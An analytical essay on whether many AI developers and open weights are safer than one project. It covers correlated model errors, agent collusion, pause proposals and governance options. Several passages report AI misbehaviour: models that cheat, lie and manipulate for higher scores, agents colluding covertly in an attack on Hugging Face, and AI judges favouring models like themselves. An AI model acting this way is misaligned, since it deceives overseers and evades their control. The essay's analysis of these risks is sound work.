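Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* warns readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The warning applies here because nobody knows the true value of p. The table is useful only for seeing how much the answer depends on independence and containment.

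In the last row, five projects are safer than one, because a single project has no rivals to contain its failure. The risk returns to the single-project level of 2% at about ten projects and then keeps rising. This is consistent with Naam's view that several laboratories are better than one, but it does not support an unlimited number. The assumption that even a few rivals could contain nine failures in ten is also generous.

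If AI systems share a flaw, each extra project adds less danger, because it mostly repeats a risk the world has already taken. But the systems are also less useful as checks, because when one fails, those that should contain it may fail in the same way. Supporters of many systems therefore can't dismiss the extra risk by saying the systems are alike, and then count on their differences for protection.

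The table also assumes that every project takes equal care. Four projects that each carry a 2% risk have a combined risk of 7.8%. If a fifth joins with a risk of 20%, the total rises to 26%, so who joins can matter more than how many do. Competition could also make every project less careful. Merging them would help only if careful people ran the merged project, which isn't guaranteed.

A single project can also take the risk more than once. If it builds five generations of AI, each with an independent 2% risk, its total risk is the same 9.6% as that of five projects that build one each. The critics would answer that one project can stop between generations, inspect each AI, and use the safe ones to help make the next one safer. That is an advantage if the project takes the time to do this. A regulator could also make several projects wait, though the critics would regard rules that strict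 as a form of centralisation.

Open weights make it harder to count the separate chances of catastrophe. Running another copy of a tested model adds little new risk of losing control, but fine-tuning could give a copy different aims. If people made 10,000 altered versions and each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 63%. The risks from real versions of one model are far from independent, and most versions would be weaker than the most advanced models. Still, a very small risk per version doesn't guarantee a small total risk when anyone can make new versions.

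The formula also applies to good outcomes. If each project has a 40% chance of finding a reliable way to control advanced AI, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five will succeed. A successful project could share its method, or show the others convincing evidence that their own systems are dangerous. The critics doubt that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. Even if one did, the others would have to adopt the method before their own AIs escaped control.

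A good example therefore has more time to spread while AI is still too weak to cause a catastrophe alone. Naam would change his mind if one AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction, which is roughly the point where AI is no longer that weak. He has good reason to want several AIs if the others can contain one that goes rogue, but if they can't, every new project puts everyone's lives at risk.

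### How different are today's models?

Researchers can't measure how similar two AIs' failures would be in a takeover, but they can compare ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two collections of models to measure how often a pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

When two models on a leaderboard of 71 both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

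Models with a common origin were even more alike. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. Two related Llama models from Meta chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Another pair, from Google and the company Writer, matched 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Thousands of fine-tuned copies of a few base models should therefore check one another much less effectively than thousands of independent systems would, and even models from different companies may not be independent.

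They also simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of that agreement is healthy, because every employer should reject an unsuitable candidate, but the result suggests that a second model's opinion may add little to the first.

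Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging the answers of three equally accurate forecasters with no consistent bias reduces the expected squared error by only 15% at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% at 0.2.

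In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model, from Alibaba, marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, though on a multiple-choice version with known answers the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%.

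Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. Flawed answer keys may explain part of this. When a question's answer key is wrong or ambiguous, good models will agree on the sensible answer and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake. As models improve, such questions make up more of their remaining errors. But flawed answer keys can't easily explain why AI judges give higher marks to models like themselves.

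None of these tests measures whether models have similar aims. Two AIs that make the same mistakes in chemistry could differ in whether they would deceive their owners, and two with different knowledge could share a tendency to deceive if their developers trained them in similar ways. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training models on human feedback, says he thinks current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If every large developer trains models this way, models from different laboratories may all have the same problem.

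There is also evidence that real diversity helps. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, the strong models gained more when the weaker models differed more from them. Developers could therefore choose checkers whose mistakes differ from those of the model being checked, rather than simply picking another company's best model.

### Would one AI report another?

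An AI that notices another's misconduct might still keep quiet or join in. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites economic research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by watching the market, without messaging one another. It also notes that AI agents may be copies of a single model, which makes it easier for them to work together. Although this helps with shared tasks, it is a drawback when some of the agents are supposed to police the rest.

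OpenAI's agents communicated covertly on message boards during the attack on Hugging Face, and if any of them tried to report the others, the warning didn't get through in time. According to Breakthrough Journal, there is little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition, but agents can cooperate in an attack without doing so. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. The case is weak evidence about how rival companies' agents would behave, because all the agents came from one company.

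Designers could reward AIs for reporting misconduct. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a bounty for any agent that flags suspicious behaviour, if an overseer confirms the report. It also proposes "shadow agents", which watch the others without competing with them and earn rewards only for detecting collusion.

False alarms would be a problem. Suppose 10 of 10,000 deals between agents are collusive, and a shadow agent catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It will produce about 109 reports, only nine of them correct. The proposal allows for imperfect reports because even a moderate chance of being caught may deter collusion. That could work for agents that want to keep trading, but it would do little to deter an AI that expected to win control before anyone could punish it.

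*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) goes further and argues that AI agents should be able to break confidentiality to protect the public. The type of rollout affects whether this would work. The developer of a closed model could train it to report wrongdoing and keep that behaviour in every copy, but might also make sure it never reported the developer. The owner of an open model could remove the behaviour by fine-tuning, and the public-spirited owners who would keep it are those whose AIs least need watching.

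### When no single system is at fault

AI systems that are each harmless could still cause a failure through how they interact, and counting bad AIs would miss it. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One*, favour communities of models that work together over single dominant models. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think AGI might first appear in such a group. They call this "patchwork AGI".

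Their example is a financial report. One agent assigns the work, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends. None of them can produce the report alone. A network of agents with enough different skills might be able to do nearly anything a person can, even though each agent had passed its own safety test. This change could happen gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for dividing up the work. Either way, people might not notice at once.

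To manage this, Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade inside a controlled market. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner. Before a risky task, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity became abnormal, such as when one group of agents began to monopolise computing power. Safety tests for each agent, human monitoring and regulation would provide further protection.

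They suggest that such a network might be easier to govern than one AGI. Nobody can read a model's weights, but overseers could record the messages and payments that pass between agents and block dangerous ones. This is a good argument for many specialised agents over one system that does everything, but a weaker one for decentralised rollout, because someone has to run the market's central register, set its rules and decide when to stop it. Anyone with an open model could also avoid these controls by running it outside the market.

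Standards would also be hard to maintain inside the market. Safety checks cost money and slow agents down, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers paid extra for certified safety. People would approve important actions, but thousands of agents might produce more requests than people could read. Tomašev and colleagues expect the safety layers to be robust only if they mostly fail for different reasons, but traders, judges and monitors that all run on similar models may fail for the same reasons.

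### A balance that leaves people out

Even if no AI ever defeated the others, their rivalry might not protect people. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no Africans took part. Those powers kept one another in check, but this didn't help the people whose land they divided. Powerful AIs with different aims might likewise gain more from a deal with one another than from fighting over human interests. When Shapira debated Kaplan, one of the questions was why the AIs in his network wouldn't simply cooperate.

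People could also lose control without any such deal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that ordinary, gradual improvements in AI could slowly remove human influence over the economy and other systems that people depend on, even without hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability. Suppose a company's AI makes 5,000 decisions a day and a manager can review 50. Reviewing one day's decisions would take 100 days. A competitor that skips the reviews will be faster, so the company will lose customers if it keeps the manager in charge.

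*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this scenario. AI becomes good enough for businesses to use everywhere, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford basic necessities. No single agent causes the disaster, so the usual remedy of finding and stopping the dangerous system doesn't apply. Most of the protection would have to come later, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

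*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable because people who are losing their jobs can still vote, strike and riot, and a government that feared them might restrict AI long before they became powerless. But some changes may be too slow or too convenient to provoke resistance, especially if AI makes most people richer at first.

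Supporters of wide access can also answer that people would have their own AIs. Kaplan wants to give millions of people a "personal superintelligence", which could bargain for its owner and warn them about bad deals. It would help most where people still have something to bargain with, such as property, a vote or enough computing power. It could do less for someone whose work nobody needs, because that person would have little to offer.

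Central control doesn't solve this problem, since a single owner of advanced AI could also stop needing other people. A single owner who wanted to stop the process might find it easier to do so, though. With many owners, each may regret the result and still be unable to change it alone. A law requiring human approval for important decisions would remove the penalty for keeping people in charge, because it would slow every competitor equally. But governments would have to enforce it on everyone who ran a capable model, including people with private copies.

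## Would a decentralised rollout be gradual, and could it be slowed?

Governments would have a better chance of enforcing such a law if AI spread slowly enough for them to learn as they went. Decentralisation doesn't guarantee a gradual rollout, though its supporters often describe it that way. This is true whether "gradual" means that AI's abilities grow gradually, that developers release it to more people gradually, or that people gradually change how they work and live with it.

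Release can be very fast. Someone with a 1 Gbit/s connection can download the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3 in a little over six hours. Adoption can be much slower. A hospital that wants to use the model has to find hardware, make sure it handles patients' records lawfully, test its advice, train staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes, which could take years. How fast AI's abilities grow depends mainly on the developers at the frontier, who can improve their models quickly whether or not they publish the weights. With the early internet, release, adoption and improvement were all gradual.

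### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society slowly, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and spreading those products through society (diffusion). In Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, language models are an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people who make simple apps with AI are early adopters. Wider changes in how people use software come later.

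The electrification of factories shows why diffusion takes so long. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor that turned the same shafts, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged their buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because there is a limit to how fast organisations and regulators can change. In a later newsletter post, *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects.

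If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people can deal with many problems as they appear. They therefore favour resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and think drastic restrictions would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposes a more active version of this idea called defensive acceleration. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* argued for speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, preferably ones that work without a central authority. Cleaner air, for example, protects people from a new virus whether or not anyone knows who made it. But AI can't speed up every part of this work equally, because people still have to do physical tasks such as installing the filters.

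Slow adoption gives less protection against people who don't have to wait for institutions to change. A criminal gang can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while the hospital it attacks is still deciding whether to buy one. AI laboratories also adopt their own tools quickly. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own AI, that OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to cut the cost of running its models by 20%, and that Kimi K3 designed a chip. AI research could therefore speed up within months even if hospitals took decades to change.

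In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. In the version on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, oliviahelens objects that AI could have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier technologies.

### How fast is AI improving?

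In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted a fixed sample of its own code that it had excluded from their training. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, predicting each token was like choosing among 2.7 equally likely options for GPT-3.5 and 2.5 for GPT-4. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

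Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further major abilities once models reach 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that a model at about 0.76 had already begun to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the new rate, instead of nearly three years at the old one.

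The faster trend covers less than a year, and predicting one company's code is only an indirect sign of what a model can do elsewhere. The trend also doesn't prove that AI has begun to improve itself. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. By contrast, Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

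### An unplanned staged release

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from an average of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open model so far and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It counted a model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of many recalculations, each based on a random selection of the test results.

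Epoch AI's test is generous to open models because, given the uncertainty in the scores, it can count an open model as level with one that scored slightly higher. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, five months earlier. On scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind, but the test could count the two models as level. If the test had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

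The lag may be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, though its data were limited. Closed laboratories also sometimes keep their best models to themselves. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. Most of these estimates fall between three and eight months.

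The lag between closed and open models works like unplanned staged access. A closed developer's customers get a new ability first, while the developer monitors its use, and a few months later anyone can download a model with a similar ability. In a planned release, the developer would widen access only after the safeguards had worked, and could wait longer if they had not. The lag, however, ends whenever somebody publishes a good enough model, whether or not anyone is ready.

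AI improves substantially during the lag between closed and open models. In May 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every four months. At that rate, a four-month lag puts open models about one doubling behind. If the best closed model can handle eight-hour tasks, the best open one can handle four-hour tasks and will reach eight hours four months later. With a six-month lag, the open model would be at a little under three hours.

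Four months is enough time for the maker of a web browser to fix a flaw, but many owners of affected systems take longer to install fixes, as happened after Heartbleed, and scientists need longer to develop a vaccine. Legislation is also slow. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow from one hour to 64 hours during a two-year term of the US Congress.

Waiting for open models to catch up would give even less protection in a sudden takeoff. Suppose the length of tasks that models can handle doubled every month, and open models stayed four months behind. Closed models would then handle tasks 16 times as long as open models could, so people with open models would find it much harder to restrain whoever owned the closed ones. Defenders would still have four months to prepare for each ability before it became public, but they would have to prepare for four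 doublings in that time, compared with one today. If open developers couldn't keep up, the lag would grow, which would give defenders longer to prepare but leave the leading laboratory with even more power.

Pachocki warns that AI could produce an avalanche of basic advances in training as soon as 2027. In *AI #194*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees a real chance of passing a point of no return that year, but thinks many forecasters have moved their predicted dates too early. He advises people to be ready for 2029 to look mostly normal. Resilience is a much better plan in this slower scenario, since most protective measures take years to put in place.

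### Could developers pause?

People could also gain time by slowing AI down. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed an early scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and the others would pause related work until they had adequate safeguards.

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from employees of frontier laboratories, asked for less than a pause. Its aim was to build tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman considered a slower pace for a similar reason, wanting enough time "for society to harden" around new capabilities.

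Amodei went further in September, calling for developers to slow down now. He had thought the idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models are useful to study, and he believes an extra year or two of work on alignment, making AI act as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

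Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check its safety work and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei doesn't want to stop training altogether, and he committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its competitors did.

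Pachocki proposed a more specific rule in November. Developers would agree not to train a model past a certain level, measured by perplexity and other metrics, until they had made a specified advance in monitoring AI. They would then set the next limit.

All these plans are easier to carry out when only a few organisations can build frontier AI. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI's future, asks why coordination should be so hard when Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead major AI companies, all say AI poses a huge risk. Thousands of groups able to train such models couldn't settle the matter in one meeting. A network like the one Goertzel wants might have no leader who could agree to stop.

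Governments could still pause the training of new open models after the weights of earlier ones are published. A few companies train the best open models in large data centres, and governments could order them to stop as long as that work remains visible. But if the open models already released were good enough to help build much better ones with modest computing power, a pause might achieve little.

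A pause would also have to include the companies that publish open models. If closed laboratories stopped for a year while open developers carried on at their current pace, the open models would catch up after four to six months. For the rest of the year, the most capable AI in the world could be available to anyone. A pause meant to make AI safer would then have ended closed developers' temporary control over its most dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI as hoping to work with other laboratories and the open-source community on tools for pacing AI development, but most of the leading open developers are Chinese.

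Some proposals would centralise computing to make a slowdown possible. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organisation that would put most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities. In a 2025 essay, Buterin suggested a less centralised method, in which chips for large data centres would work only while three international bodies signed a fresh approval each week. Each approval would cover every chip at once, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's chips and leave another's running. He thought such a system could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. That would slow everyone down without giving one owner a monopoly on AI. But chipmakers would first have to build the system into their products, and older chips would keep working without it.

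### Who would check, and who would benefit?

Even if there were only a few developers, they could cheat on an agreement to slow down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with nuclear treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. Amodei uses those agreements as a model for a speed limit on self-improving AI, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers the idea of pacing to a pause.

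Perplexity could be a partial answer, but scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 120. The model that divides the passage into 120 tokens scores 1.0 per token, while the one that divides it into 160 scores 0.75 and looks much more advanced. Laboratories could avoid this by dividing the total error by the number of letters instead, and they could also use the same test text. Microsoft has already run one of its models on OpenAI's test text and reported 0.819, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. Other countries would still have to trust each laboratory to test its best model.

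Amodei's evaluators are meant to remove the need for that trust, and he cites the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators paid far less than the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if they are paid as much, the money will come from the company's investors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Voluntary evaluators could still catch honest mistakes, but a company that wanted to break its promise could dismiss them, so they would need legal powers to enforce a pause.

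Critics also suspect the leading companies want rules that keep them ahead. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, calling the plan "a cartel by any other name". A licence that costs $50 million would barely affect a company with $50 billion in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. Limits on the rate of progress could also protect whoever was ahead when the limits began. David Sacks, an investor and frequent critic of Amodei, says that if the companies don't want superintelligence, they can simply agree not to build it.

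Sacks's reply would work only if every important developer joined, since those who stopped would lose ground to those who didn't. The suspicion about motives is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the danger isn't real. The New Indian Express notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which makes it harder to believe the company controls its regulator. A government could reduce the advantage to incumbents by applying the limits only above a certain level of capability, so smaller companies could catch up during a pause. That would bring more developers to the frontier, which would make the next pause harder to arrange.

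Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The New Indian Express describes a model of such a race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the more the winner stands to gain, the less room there is for an agreement that both sides would rationally accept. Wide release could therefore make a pause more attractive, because a country gains less by winning if everyone else soon has nearly the same AI. But it would also give both countries more developers to monitor.

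## What lies between a few laboratories and release to everyone?

If a government finds thousands of developers too many to monitor and a single owner too powerful, it has options between these. A company could sell shares to people worldwide while keeping its model weights secret, or publish its weaker models and withhold the stronger ones. Each design in the table spreads one kind of control and leaves the other kinds concentrated.

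| Design | What it spreads | Who decides | Who can be excluded | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release by tested risk | Weights of models that pass | Evaluators, or the developer if no law applies | Anyone without clearance for a riskier model | A test misses a danger, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Staged access | Use of the model | The laboratory, or a government that puts pressure on it | Competitors, foreigners and small organisations | Access becomes a favour, or never widens |
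| Open global investment | Profits and some votes | Holders of the most votes, under the host country's laws | People without savings | Founders or the host government take control |
| Research commons | Computing power for research | Whoever allocates computing time | Rejected applicants, and perhaps foreigners | It falls too far behind the frontier to matter |
| Closed rivals with open models behind them | A choice of suppliers, and older abilities for everyone | Each company for its own models | Anyone cut off from the newest closed models | Open models catch up too soon, or companies stop publishing them |

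### Release by tested risk

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that people can manage the risks. It wants evaluators to set safety thresholds and governments to enforce the rules. It also notes that open-weight models vary widely. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times as large as others, so one rule for all of them would make little sense.

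A regulator might, for example, let anyone publish a model that gives novices no useful help with pathogens, limit a riskier one to approved laboratories, and allow access to the most dangerous only through an online service. The middle tier is hard to maintain. Suppose a developer gives the weights to 200 approved laboratories, each with an independent 1% chance of leaking them within a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 87%. With 20 laboratories it falls to 18%, but most researchers would then have no access to the weights.

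Licences can't replace control over the copies. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Özcan and colleagues note that its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work anyway. They also found no common standard for release in 2025, so one company could publish a model that another would have withheld as too dangerous. Even a good standard would apply only to the version evaluators tested. Users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and a regulator can't move a published model back to a stricter tier.

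### Access in stages

Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose who got their most capable models for computer security, through their programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in July the White House began deciding which companies and agencies could have the latest models. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, but the government had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6.

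Under staged access, whoever chooses the early users can hand out a valuable favour. A laboratory may put its biggest customers first, and a government its allies. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make this harder.

### Shares in place of weights

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading the ownership of AGI. One or more companies would build it, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, could still block unsafe products or halt development until a company met its standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks the present system is already roughly like this, and that well-established property rights may be more dependable than an institution invented for AGI.

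Bostrom compares how unequal the alternatives would be using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. It would be 0.96 if every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any. Many people could not buy any shares, but he suggests that governments and charities could buy some for them.

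The comparison works better for money than for power. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and some founders' shares carry 1,000. If the public held 990 ordinary shares and the founders held ten of theirs, the founders would receive 1% of the profits and cast 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread too, but the founders would have to agree.

Shareholders also depend on the host government keeping its promise when it is most tempted to break it. Bostrom proposes putting some data centres in other countries, which could seize them as a last resort. Owning shares also doesn't guarantee access to a model. In June 2026, a foreigner with shares in Anthropic would have kept the shares but lost access to Fable 5.

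### A public commons, or closed rivals with open followers

The research commons that Konwinski proposes would spread the ability to do frontier research. Two committees of the US House of Representatives suggested something similar in November 2026. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, their "national American open-weight initiative" would combine public computing power, shared testing tools, and "lawful access" to leading American models for training.

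That access could matter more than the computing power. If closed laboratories let the initiative distil their models, it could produce good open ones far more cheaply than by starting from scratch. The laboratories would be helping a competitor, so Congress would probably have to pay or compel them. The initiative would also have to decide which of its models were safe to publish, which would again require tests. Because the initiative is national, foreign researchers might get its finished models but have no say in making them.

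In late 2026, several closed rivals were at the frontier and open models were some months behind, an arrangement nobody had designed. Distillation helps keep that gap small. Anthropic says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If so, a successful crackdown on it would give defenders longer to prepare but leave customers with a weaker alternative to the closed companies.

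### Safeguards for a single project

If all the work went into one project, its safeguards would have to replace the checks that competitors provide elsewhere. Forethought suggested letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. In the single-company version of his plan, Bostrom adds charities among the shareholders, background checks on technical staff to prevent spying, and a board that meets unusually often and has its own resources for oversight.

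Elected politicians could supervise a state project, but Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed. Vice-president Harry Truman knew nothing of it until he succeeded Franklin Roosevelt, who had died in office. Several governments could share a project, as European states share the physics laboratory CERN. A project under the United Nations would include even more people, but Bostrom doubts that those who now hold power would agree to it, or that it could move fast enough to compete.

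Private companies have accepted some similar checks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement that six companies signed in September. They promised to monitor their models and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that an independent committee should hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027. The agreement is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk its reputation and perhaps lose customers to competitors, which a single project would not have.

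### The letter for open weights

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) came soon after the release of Kimi K3, while American officials were considering action against Chinese developers. Its case is mainly economic. Open weights let businesses, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training their own, use cheap models for ordinary work, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, while competition brings prices down.

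On safety, the letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace, but still calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product its maker can withdraw, but much riskier for open weights, because nobody can withdraw the copies. The letter discusses cyberattacks but never mentions biological weapons, where its claim about defenders is weakest.

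It recommends that the government provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, fund shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". It also defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for specific laws against unlawful copying of closed models rather than broad limits.

Besides the big chip and cloud companies, the signatories listed in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) include companies that make open models, such as Meta and Mistral, companies that host them for customers, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, and companies that use them. DoorDash, a delivery company, uses several families of Chinese models. SpaceX had agreed to buy Anysphere, whose coding tool Cursor relied on a model built from Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's reasons for signing are less obvious, because it mostly sells closed models, but the letter doesn't commit signatories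 to publish anything. None of the leading Chinese developers of open models signed.

### Why Anthropic did not sign

Dario Amodei gave the reasons in a statement for Anthropic three days later. He said the company had never called for a ban on open weights, and described open models without dangerous abilities as a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to dominate other countries or repress its own people. The danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights, since it could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to the army.

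He is also worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that doesn't do what people intend. He wrote that open weights may increase those risks, but that forbidding American businesses to use them wouldn't help, because businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

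Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and increase competition for some uses. He rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. The tests he wants would have to be worldwide to work. He thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too.

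All three measures could also benefit Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its business customers kept paying premium prices. Limits on chips and distillation would hold back its cheapest competitors. Compulsory tests would probably be harder on open developers, since a closed developer whose model failed could add monitoring to its service and try again. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, which would have helped Anthropic more directly than any of these measures. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because export controls reduce the number of customers for its chips.

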